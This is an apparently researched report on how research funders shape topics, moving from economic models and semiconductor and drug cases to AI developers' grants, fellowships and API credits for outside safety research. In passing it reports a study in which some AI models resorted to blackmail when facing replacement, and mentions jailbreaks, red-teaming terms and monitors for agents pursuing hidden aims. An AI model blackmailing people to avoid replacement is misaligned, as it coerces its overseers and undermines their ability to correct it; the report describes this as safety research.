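A university pays R, and its scientist follows the practical line with probability α. The stage is therefore worth αpV − R.

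A company's scientist always follows the practical line, but he demands a wage of R + (1 − α)z because there is a 1 − α chance that he will have to do work he doesn't want to do. So the stage is worth pV − R − (1 − α)z.

The company's figure minus the university's is (1 − α)(pV − z). Company control is therefore better whenever pV, the expected value of success, is greater than z, the burden on the scientist of doing unwanted work. The value of α doesn't affect this rule, because an order changes the work, and burdens the scientist, only when he would rather do something else.

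University work is worth paying for only if αpV is greater than R. University control therefore makes sense when pV is between R/α and z. If pV is below R/α, nobody should fund the stage.

### A three-stage example

A hypothetical project has three stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success if the scientist follows the practical line. The final product is worth 100. The base wage is 2, and doing unwanted work is as bad for the scientist as losing 12. There is a 0.6 chance that he prefers the practical line, so a company must pay him 2 + 0.4 × 12 = 6.8.

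The calculation starts at the last stage and works backwards, because success at an earlier stage is worth whatever the next stage should yield.

| Stage | Value of success (V) | pV | Worth under company control | Worth under university control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 50 | 43.2 | 28 |
| Second | 43.2 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 10.96 |
| First | 14.8 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 2.44 |

At the last stage, company control yields 0.5 × 100 − 6.8 = 43.2, well above the university's 28. It also does better at the second stage. But at the first stage, pV is only 7.4, which is less than the scientist's dislike of unwanted work, valued at 12. The gain from directing the scientist therefore doesn't justify the higher wage, and the university does better.

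Aghion and colleagues proved that whenever a project needs both a university and a company, the university should go first, even if some stages are much riskier than others.

They also worked out what happens if a company takes over too soon. In their example, a project has eight stages, and each scientist has a 10 per cent chance of success at each one. Under the best plan, universities handle the first three stages and the project has a 7.8 per cent chance of reaching the market. If a company takes over after the first stage, the chance falls to 4.4 per cent, because the company's scientists cost more and it hires too few of them. The example favours universities, since it assumes that academic scientists cost nothing.

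The three-stage example also favors universities, because it assumes the company pays more than three times the university's wage, a much larger gap than Stern found. If the company had to pay only 25 per cent more, it should control all three stages. Aghion and colleagues argue that Stern's figures understate the gap, because scientists who would never work for a company don't appear among those with company offers. Companies also have to pay supervisors to direct the scientists.

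Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, offers some evidence that redirecting scientists is expensive. He studied competitions in which the National Institutes of Health set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. From scientists' decisions about whether to apply, he estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million in grant money in return for changing her research by 30 per cent. That is more than the agency awards under any of its common grants, though it does not give a value for z because it is not salary.

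Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the agency wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), he added that targeted grants may still be worth the extra cost, because more productive scientists apply for them.

### When the public values the result more than the funder does

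So far, V has been the full value of the result, but a company will count only its own share. The following case, which Aghion and colleagues do not work through, applies their formulas to hypothetical numbers.

Suppose the final product is worth 100 to the public but only 10 to the funder, and everything else stays the same. At the last stage, the funder would expect to lose 1.8 if it directed the scientist, because 0.5 × 10 − 6.8 = −1.8. It would do better to pay a university scientist without directing him, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. A directed project would be worth 43.2 to the public, compared with 28 for the university project, but this funder has no reason to pay for it.

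At the second stage, the funder will not fund any research. Success at that stage would be worth only 1 to the funder, so it would expect to lose 1.7 even if it funded a university scientist. Yet the project would be worth 6.4 to the public if universities did both remaining stages. SRC's search for a new switch, which relied mostly on public money, fits this pattern.

The public can lose even more when the funder chooses between projects. Suppose the funder can pay for only one last-stage university project. The sensors that last a hundred years inside a dam are worth 100 to the public and 10 to the funder, while better solder for cars is worth 20 to each. The funder expects a gain of 1 from the sensors and 4 from the solder, so it chooses the solder. The public's expected gain is then 4 instead of 28. This loss comes entirely from letting the funder choose the question, since the solder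 project is useful and nobody has hidden a result or done poor research.

A public body could fund the sensors instead, or pay the company enough to make them worthwhile. Otherwise, the case for letting a company choose late-stage questions is strong only where its profits roughly match the public benefit.

### Freedom to wander, and small incentives

In the basic model, a scientist who leaves the practical line of research achieves nothing of value. Aghion and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the scientist stumble on an idea that opens new lines of research, all too far from a product for any company to pursue.

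Company control rules out such discoveries, so it is now better only if pV is greater than z plus the expected value of the new lines. In the three-stage example, the second stage would move from the company to the university if that expected value were more than 9.6. The economists cite, as suggestive support, a study of 49 venture-backed companies in which only one changed its core line of business.

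SRC doesn't fit neatly into either half of the model, because its professors remain university employees and nobody has to apply. The closest case in the paper is a university that pays a small bonus for practical work. Scientists with a mild preference for other work accept the bonus, while those with strong objections are free to refuse.

Suppose a scientist is equally likely to need 3 or 21 in extra pay to accept unwanted work, so the average is still 12. A bonus of 3 would raise the chance that a university scientist does practical work from 0.6 to 0.8, while average pay would rise only from 2 to 2.6. At the first stage of the earlier example, the project would then be worth 3.32, more than under company control or complete academic freedom. At the last stage, company control would still be better. Persuading every university scientist to do practical work would take a bonus of 21, and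 a company could hire them more cheaply.

A list of research needs can work in the same way. A professor with almost no preference between two materials may choose the one that firms want, while a colleague committed to another material looks for money elsewhere. This works only if other funding exists. Without it, refusing a grant may end the colleague's research, and the incentive is no longer small.

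### Does the funder know the answer it needs?

The stage model assumes that a company knows which line of work is practical. In the three-stage example, the company would have to pick correctly about 70 per cent of the time to do better than the university at the last stage. That may be easy when the problem is a cracked solder joint, but harder when the funder has never heard of the useful technology.

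Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, tested this in a US Air Force programme that gives research contracts to small businesses. Some competitions specified the product in detail, for example a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need. The economists studied 2,283 firms that had never won an award before, comparing those that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost.

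Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later selling technology to the military by 11.4 percentage points and its chance of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning an award on a specified topic raised neither, though it made the firm more likely to win another award from the same programme. Part of the difference came from openness itself rather than from the kind of firm that applied. Even among specified topics, winners patented more when the topic was less precise.

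These results count against the stage model, which predicts that direction should help with applied work, the kind these awards paid for. The most likely explanation is that the Air Force didn't know what was available. Many firms with open awards were adapting products they had developed for civilian customers. The result may not apply to professors, who often have no product to adapt, and one of the economists worked for the Air Force. Still, the result is a good reason for a funder to describe the problem it wants solved and leave the solution to the applicants.

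### How a funder can mislead a field without corrupting anyone

A funder does not need to give orders or offer bonuses if it can find scientists who already work the way it wants. Holman and Bruner (2017) argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* that drug companies misled heart specialists in this way.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Some researchers expected the drugs to prevent heart attacks, because an irregular heartbeat came before most of them. Bernard Lown's more cautious group at Harvard judged a drug by whether patients lived longer, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle judged it by whether heartbeats became regular, which took days or weeks.

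Companies funded researchers who used the quicker test. They published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and other scientists adopted their test. When Winkle found that the drugs could have deadly side effects and began to study them more rigorously, companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. Estimates of the number of deaths from the drugs run to tens of thousands or more.

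Holman and Bruner point out that Morganroth used the same methods before and after he worked with the companies. But the researchers also had conflicts of interest, so this history alone cannot show that selection was enough to mislead the field. The two philosophers therefore built a computer model in which money never affects a scientist's judgement.

The model has 20 scientists who must decide whether to give patients a drug. Patients do well 50 per cent of the time without it and 45 per cent with it. In each round, every scientist runs trials of whichever option she thinks is better, then revises her beliefs using her own results and her colleagues'. The scientists use different methods, so one's method might show the drug succeeding 52 per cent of the time and another's only 40 per cent, although both scientists are honest.

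A company then funds any researcher whose method makes the drug look good enough, for example by showing a success rate above 48 per cent. The money pays for 20 or 100 more trials a round, on top of the 50 to 100 she would have run anyway. The company does not change her method or tell her what to believe.

A scientist who runs extra trials with company money influences the field in two ways. Her colleagues see more of her results, and she trains more of their successors. Scientists occasionally leave, and each newcomer is more likely to learn the methods of a productive scientist. Suppose all 20 scientists would run 75 trials each without company money, and ten of them qualify for it. If the money pays for 100 extra trials each, the chance that one of those ten trains the next newcomer rises from 50 to 70 per cent.

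In the simulations, company money made scientists less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger grants did more harm. The effect depended on scientists using different methods, because if they all used the same one, the company had no one to select. Differences in method did some harm even without company money, because a misleading method could spread by chance.

When a public agency funded the most productive scientists, it made the field less reliable, because many of them were productive thanks to company grants. The agency did much better if it ignored company-funded trials when judging productivity.

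### What the selection model leaves out

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows in advance how each scientist's method will perform, which no real company could. In their version, the company has to learn this by funding scientists and watching their results. They expected this change to weaken the company's influence, but the company still pulled the field away from the truth, and more easily when methods varied more. Adding a second funder that chose scientists at random made it harder for the company to do this.

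The company in the model is powerful in other ways, however, because it can afford to fund all 100 scientists, and scientists without funding produce no results. *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning* (2025) also found that industry influence remained a plausible threat in a less simplified model with very optimistic assumptions.

Holman and Bruner also assume that the drug is worse than no treatment, so the methods the company likes are usually the misleading ones. If the drug were better than no treatment, the same grants would help scientists reach the right answer. The model shows that selective funding can mislead an honest field, but not how often it does. The danger is greater when a company pays for tests of its own product, whether a drug or an AI system.

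The simulated scientists also never ask which method is best, and no regulator makes them agree on one. In the real case, several researchers with industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* (Beyermann, 2025) argues that the rules for bringing drugs to market limit industry's influence by reducing the variety of methods. If a regulator demands evidence that patients live longer, for example, a company gains less by funding researchers who measure only heartbeats.

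The model's largest omission is the choice of question, because everyone in it studies the same one. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) shows that a funder can mislead people by paying for accurate answers to a different question. One of its examples is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on exercise and weight.

Suppose that sugary drinks and lack of exercise are the only two possible causes of a rise in obesity, that either would be enough, and that each independently has a one in two chance of being present. Once obesity has risen, the chance that drinks contributed is two in three. Good research then shows that lack of exercise is definitely a cause. That already explains the rise, so the chance that drinks also contributed falls to one in two. This is the correct conclusion from the evidence, but if drinks are in fact a cause, accurate research has moved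 people further from the truth.

Companies with opposing interests can partly offset each other's influence on which questions researchers study. In the mid-twentieth century, the sugar industry funded research linking fat to heart disease, while egg and dairy groups funded research linking sugar to it.

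## How do AI developers support academic safety research, and who picks the topics?

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and how to keep them under human control. It also includes testing how people could misuse the systems, for example to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

AI developers support safety research outside their own companies with grants, fellowships, computing credits and access to their models. They have no equivalent of SRC's single list of needs and single committee, so who picks the topics depends on the funding programme. Anthropic's researchers propose the projects in its fellowship programme. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British government programme that already had a topic list and reviewed applications. In most other cases, the developer publishes areas of interest, researchers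 propose projects that fit, and the developer chooses among them.

### Pooled money and direct calls

The AI Safety Fund is the closest thing AI developers have to SRC, because rival companies pay into it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it with philanthropic donors in October 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The four companies are founding members of the Forum, an industry body. The donors included the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The companies and donors together committed a little over $10 million, which is less than SRC offered universities in the spring of 2024 alone.

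The non-profit Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. It planned to draw on the companies' technical expertise, as it explained in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). In late 2024 the fund asked for proposals on four subjects: biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The last call closed in January 2025, but the winners were not announced until December.

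The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. The grants total more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each. Only four went to universities, including Morgan State University, which is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The others went to non-profits and companies such as Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that pursue hidden aims. The announcement attributes the selection to a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or give the contract terms.

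The fund has moved closer to its corporate donors since then. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over managing the fund. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects that deal with urgent obstacles. That may be a sensible use of a small sum, but it leaves little room for professors whose questions are unusual or take a long time to answer.

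Anthropic also ran its own call for tests that measure what AI systems can do, but it had closed by January 2025. Its continuing support for outside researchers consists of fellowships and credits.

### A government body in the middle

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI follow human intent. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at about £5.6 million of the £27 million total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project, as do governments and charities.

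OpenAI's reasons for funding outside researchers fit the economists' stage model, in which early research goes better when scientists choose their own questions. It said developers were well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. It wanted independent researchers to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap".

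The institute wrote the topic list itself and arranged it by academic discipline. Five of the seven advisers who guide the programme's research focus are university professors. The list is also less binding than SRC's, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* allows applicants to propose other questions about preventing AI systems from acting dangerously. But the institute also sends applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research for ideas, so developers' priorities can still influence them indirectly.

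The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes the selection process:

1. Applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest.
2. Staff checked who was eligible, and experts called research sponsors judged the ideas.
3. Shortlisted applicants spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a research sponsor's help.
4. A panel that excluded those sponsors assessed the full applications.
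5. A selection board made the final decisions.

Keeping the sponsors off the panel matters because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. A proposal also had to meet all five of the institute's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice and the strength of the team. SRC ranks scientific merit first, but at the institute an original idea could not make up for a lack of relevance.

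The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of the funded projects have little direct connection to developers' upcoming products. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that might make the resulting model easier to predict.

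OpenAI said its money would not influence the selection process. This is believable because applications had closed in September 2025, and the institute introduced OpenAI as a backer when it announced the 60 winners. But OpenAI was speaking only for itself, and the programme's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria and set different grant terms. A developer could therefore still have a say over a particular project, even with a government body involved.

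The winners' obligations resemble those of SRC's professors. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), winners own their inventions but give the programme a free licence that it can pass on to others. They typically speak to a research sponsor every month. They must report on milestones before they are paid, and file a final report. The limits on publication are vaguer than SRC's 60-day rule. They depend on the funder and the project, so a researcher would need to read her own agreement to find out how freely she could publish.

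The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million but are meant for short projects. The institute recommended 6 to 24 months for most projects and 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly. It would pay doctoral students for work on a project but did not intend to fund a full four-year doctorate, so a professor training a student in alignment research has to find the rest of the money elsewhere. The institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026 but now considers a similar programme that year unlikely, according to *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

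### Fellowships

Anthropic has much more influence over the topics in its fellowship programme. Fellows spend four months on research that fits the company's priorities. Anthropic says its mentors "pitch" project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. The result should be something public, such as a paper.

For the cohorts that started in mid-2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. That comes to roughly $125,000 over four months, more than SRC's packaging call offered a project for a whole year. The programme began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Some of its newer tracks are less obviously connected with safety. USC Viterbi's *Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists one on the performance of machine learning systems and another on reinforcement learning, which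 trains models by rewarding good results.

Applicants don't need a doctorate or published papers, so a fellowship is closer to a junior research job than to a university grant. More than 35 per cent of past fellows have joined Anthropic full-time. About 70 per cent of SRC's fellows and scholars took jobs with its members, but they could choose among dozens of rival firms. Anthropic's fellows spend four months getting to know one company while working on problems its staff suggested.

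Over 65 per cent of fellows have published work from the programme, and some of it was quickly put to use. One fellow developed a method that can block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) after seeing only a few examples, and Anthropic built it into its safeguards. Other fellows put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, an unflattering result for the industry. But Anthropic chose these examples, so they can't show what happens when a fellow wants to study something no mentor has suggested.

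OpenAI (2026) announced a newer programme, a pilot safety fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. The company named priority areas, including safety evaluation, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, and it selects the fellows. They receive a monthly stipend, mentoring and computing support, and must produce a substantial piece of work such as a paper or a dataset. They do not get access to OpenAI's internal systems.

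### Credits

Credits are much smaller than fellowships, but a researcher can use them without leaving her university. They pay for use of a developer's API, which lets a researcher's software send text to a model and receive its replies. A study that puts 10,000 questions to a model needs this automated access.

Anthropic and OpenAI both normally offer researchers up to $1,000 in credits. An Anthropic fellow gets about 15 times as much for computing every month. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) limits the credits to safety and alignment topics "we consider high priority". Staff review applications once a month and may reject one for any reason, without explanation. Since thousands arrive each month, this may be the only practical way to run the scheme, but rejected applicants can't tell whether their topic was the problem.

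OpenAI publishes a list of research interests that includes alignment, fairness, misuse and how models work internally, but it also welcomes other questions. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, reviewers check whether a proposal is relevant to the programme's research priorities. The programme's credits last a year.

OpenAI doesn't choose the topics when it supports research outside safety. In July 2026 it offered 100,000 academics one year of access roughly equal to its $200-a-month subscription, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The company said that its strategy was "not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". A chemist can therefore get about $2,400 worth of access without working on a listed topic, while a safety researcher who wants $1,000 of credits has to persuade the company that her question is relevant.

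### A list with no money attached

Developers can also influence research by publishing the questions they want answered. Anthropic did this in January 2025 with *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, in which members of its alignment team described problems they thought important. Anthropic's staff had met many researchers who wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe but didn't know what work developers would find useful. The team called its list a "tasting menu" and offered no funding for the work.

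One item is activation monitoring. As a model writes an answer, it produces internal numbers called activations. A researcher can train a simple program, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activations that appears when the model is writing insecure code. The probe could catch faults that are hard to see in the code itself. But the researcher will probably have to train it on invented examples, so it may miss the insecure code that the model writes on its own. Anthropic wanted research that would make such monitoring reliable enough for real products.

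SRC's 2024 environmental call named specific problem chemicals, such as PFAS, but left professors to work out what to do about them. Anthropic described a technique, an example and the weakness it most wanted someone to fix. A graduate student could start work on the probe from Anthropic's description alone, but she would still have to plan most of the chemistry to work on SRC's research need.

A professor can ignore Anthropic's list without penalty, while an SRC applicant who ignores SRC's research needs risks exclusion. But the list has more influence than its modest description suggests. Anthropic refers people interested in its fellowships to the list, and the UK institute recommended it to applicants for public money. A young researcher who hopes for a fellowship, credits or a grant therefore has good reason to start with a problem from the list.

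### Why access can matter more than money

A professor can buy a chip and cut it open to study why it cracked, without asking the manufacturer. She can't do this with a closed AI model such as Claude, because the developer keeps the model on its own computers. She can send it questions and read the answers, but she needs the developer's permission to do more.

This matters a lot for activation monitoring, because an ordinary API account doesn't reveal a model's activations, and Anthropic's credits cover only its standard public models. Even with a larger grant, an outside professor who takes up Anthropic's suggestion will usually have to test her probe on an open model, which anyone can download and examine, and hope that the results also apply to Claude.

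Developers can also restrict what researchers ask a model. To test whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, a researcher has to ask for help that the terms of use forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) argued that such terms, and the way companies enforced them, discouraged good-faith safety testing. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for running the tests or releasing the results. *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* (Goldman) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta among the companies whose terms often prohibited this work.

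Companies can find it hard to tell researchers from criminals because their messages can look the same. To deal with this, Longpre and his co-authors proposed two voluntary promises, summarised in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would agree not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow established practices for reporting security flaws, and not to close those researchers' accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

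The two companies' credit programmes still don't offer that protection. Anthropic told applicants in March 2026 that they were not exempt from its usage policy, even if they were deliberately trying to break a model's safeguards. It suggested they apply to its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find weaknesses in those safeguards. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them. OpenAI tells safety researchers who think it has suspended them by mistake to file an appeal.

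Anthropic's exemption puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a researcher who wants to test Anthropic's safeguards as thoroughly as possible is better off if she already has a friend at the company. SRC also favours professors it knows, but a professor it turns down can still study solder. A researcher who loses her Claude account over a jailbreak study can't continue the study, even if someone else is funding it.

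Some researchers have responded by building their own models. Stella Biderman helped found EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, after OpenAI released its GPT-3 model without the code. She didn't want a model's developers to "control who can do what studies", she told The Chronicle of Philanthropy for *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). EleutherAI has published models that anyone can examine, though it too has taken money from the AI companies Hugging Face and Stability AI. Its annual budget of under $3 million is too small to build the largest models. Researchers can use open models to study general questions about how AI works, but not to find out whether a particular closed model is safe.

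METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, deliberately spread its funding among several foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article. But it still depends on developers for access. It tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the companies' permission, which METR has acknowledged no law requires them to give. A company that disliked its findings could refuse to share the next model, and METR's diverse funding would not prevent this. The article gives no example of this happening, but an evaluator could feel pressure even if no company threatened it.

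### How much of the money comes from developers?

No reliable figure exists for the share of outside safety research that AI developers pay for. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that one philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, directs 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding. The rest comes from governments and other donors as well as companies, so the developers' share can't be worked out by subtraction. The estimate is also shaky because the article describes the same $336 million once as Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011.

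Company contributions are hard to isolate, partly because companies often give jointly. The AI Safety Fund's announcements don't separate the companies' money from the philanthropists', and the Alignment Project's announcement gives a figure for OpenAI but not for Anthropic or Microsoft. Some donors are also hard to classify. Tallinn gave to the AI Safety Fund as a philanthropist, but he also led an early investment round in Anthropic.

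The total also depends on what counts as outside research. If all 200 or so Anthropic fellows had been on the mid-2026 terms, the programme would have cost about $25 million, more than three times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. That money belongs in the developers' share if the fellows count as independent researchers, but not if they count as trainees working on the company's own agenda.

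### SRC and two AI programmes compared

The table sets SRC's packaging call for 2025 beside the Alignment Project's first round and Anthropic's fellowships.

| Step | SRC packaging call | Alignment Project | Anthropic fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suggests the topics | Member firms | UK AI Security Institute, which also accepts other questions | Anthropic mentors |
| First application | One-page white paper that names a coded need | Expression of interest | Personal application |
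| Next stage | Five-page proposal, by invitation | Full application, prepared with a research sponsor | Fellow chooses and shapes a project with a mentor |
| Who selects | Member-company advisers and SRC staff | Separate panel, then a selection board; funders may also score | Anthropic |
| Money | Up to $105,000 a year | £50,000 to £1 million per project | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing |
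| Length | Three years, with annual renewal | Usually 6 to 24 months | Four months |
| Contact during the work | Calls with industry liaisons every four to eight weeks | Typically monthly calls with a research sponsor | Close work with a mentor |
| Publication | Drafts go to SRC 60 days ahead | Limits depend on funder and project | A public result is the aim |

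## Has developer money narrowed academic safety research?

There is little direct evidence that developers' money has narrowed academic safety research, although academic AI researchers increasingly rely on companies' models. Safety research has gaps, especially on what happens once the public starts using AI products. But university researchers neglect most of the same topics as company researchers, and money is only one possible reason.

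SRC's critics said firms favoured problems close to their next products. Critics of AI developers usually complain that safety research concentrates on disasters future systems might cause and neglects the harm today's products do. If the critics of AI developers are right, safety research is too narrow, but not too short-term.

### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). An AI model helped pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

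The companies' safety work increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which developers do before they release a model. Company researchers paid less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias, although Strauss and colleagues show this decline only in a chart.

They also searched the whole collection for words connected with risky uses of AI. About 6 per cent of the university papers and 4 per cent of the company papers matched. The table gives the number of papers on each subject, with credit for joint papers divided between institutions.

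| Subject | Six universities | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Behaviour, including flattery, persuasion and addiction | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Overall, the universities published about 2.3 times as many papers as the companies. They published more than six times as many on misinformation but only slightly more on accuracy. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a court case, so a company has a commercial reason to fix that fault. It has less reason to find out whether people use its product too much. But the universities did little research on this either. None of the 22 papers on behaviour, from either group, dealt with addiction or with people who form relationships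 with chatbots.

The word search counted a paper as medical if the title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so it could easily miss a study of teenagers who confide in a chatbot at home. The six universities are also among the richest and best connected in the field, and researchers elsewhere may have different interests.

### Why the comparison can't isolate funding

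Strauss and colleagues recorded where authors worked but not who funded their research. A Stanford professor counts as an academic whether her grant comes from OpenAI or the federal government. If company money had drawn professors towards alignment, their papers would make university research look more like company research. The small difference between the two groups could therefore mean that developers have influenced academics a great deal, or that both groups had the same reasons for choosing the same topics.

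One such reason is that only the developer has records of what millions of people ask its chatbot and how it replies. A professor with no company money may still choose to study a model in the laboratory because she can't observe it in use.

Ideas could also narrow academic safety research. Strauss and colleagues partly blame the gaps on commercial incentives, but they also blame a philosophy that gives great weight to unlikely catastrophes. They think it spread from early writers on AI risk to companies and then to university centres. A student who wants a developer's grant may already have chosen alignment because she fears human extinction.

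The categories also don't clearly separate safety research from product development. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making a model functional and helpful. A chatbot that follows instructions better is safer in some ways and easier to sell, so a developer might pay for that research even if it didn't care about safety.

### Has safety research displaced other work?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers many more universities. Silva used AI models to help sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety research grew from about 35 accepted papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent) to about 1,300 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), and overtook ethics research. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned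 race.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The AI models had to assign each paper to one class. Their instructions defined ethics as research on harm to people and groups, and safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. A paper mainly about racial discrimination by a chatbot would probably have counted as ethics, even if the discrimination was dangerous.

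The figures also don't show that safety research replaced research on present harms. The study's three ethics conferences accepted 138 papers in 2020, when only two of the conferences met, and 459 in 2025. Their paper count grew slightly faster than the total for all ten conferences in the study. A new subject can take a larger share of a field without anyone abandoning an old one, as with SRC's money for silicon.

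AI safety and AI ethics have separate research communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that researchers in each field worked mostly with others in the same field. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), ethics research covers effects on workers and the environment much more than safety research does, while most attempts to explain a model's internal workings belong to safety. A developer that funds only safety research can therefore leave out whole subjects without rejecting any proposals on them.

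### How much do academics depend on companies?

Concern about academic dependence on industry is older than most of the developers' safety programmes. In 2021 Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's funding of science. In 2023 Aitken and colleagues found that AI language research relied heavily on models and other tools built by companies. More recent studies measure several kinds of dependence, and their findings are mixed.

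Direct company funding seems modest. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten top AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year in their data. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers between 2018 and 2022. SRC, by contrast, once supported over half of all generic research on silicon.

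Gnewuch and Ruas also looked for narrowing by measuring the share of citations that went to the ten fields company-funded papers cited most. The share was 77 per cent for company-funded papers, 75 per cent for papers with other funders and 72 per cent for papers with no outside funding. Even this small difference probably overstates the effect of company money, because they chose the ten fields based on what company-funded papers cited.

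Acknowledgements miss many company ties, however. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, searched public records for ties between four technology companies and the researchers who wrote 295 prominent papers. For 49 per cent of the papers, they found recent funding, collaboration or employment that journal rules would require authors to disclose, but readers could have identified a company tie from only 20 per cent. Academic editors' CVs showed that public records had revealed only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded those editors. If AI researchers similarly leave ties undisclosed, the true share of company-funded papers could be well above 9 per cent.

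Co-authorship gives a more confusing picture:

- Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, studied 104,226 papers that cite AI models. In computer science, the share with a company co-author fell from 19.2 per cent in 2018–2022 to 9.1 per cent in 2023–2025.
- Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, counted AI papers that researchers had posted online before publication. Papers with both academic and company authors went from 20 per cent in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2025.
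- *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that collaboration with industry has risen in most areas of AI.

The fall in the share of joint work that Maganur and Kejriwal report may not be real. They couldn't classify about a third of the papers, so they checked 50 of the unclassified ones from each year by hand. Joint work made up 30 per cent of the 2025 sample but no more than 20 per cent of the 2021 sample. With the unclassified papers included, the joint share is a little over a quarter in both years.

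Academics could have fewer industry co-authors and still depend on industry just as much. In Trišović and Sivaloganathan's data, the share of papers that built on or modified a model fell after 2022, while the share that used one unchanged rose. Papers increasingly used models that researchers can reach only through a company's API. This could also affect how students are trained, because a student who sends questions to a closed model learns how it behaves but gets less practice at examining or changing its internals.
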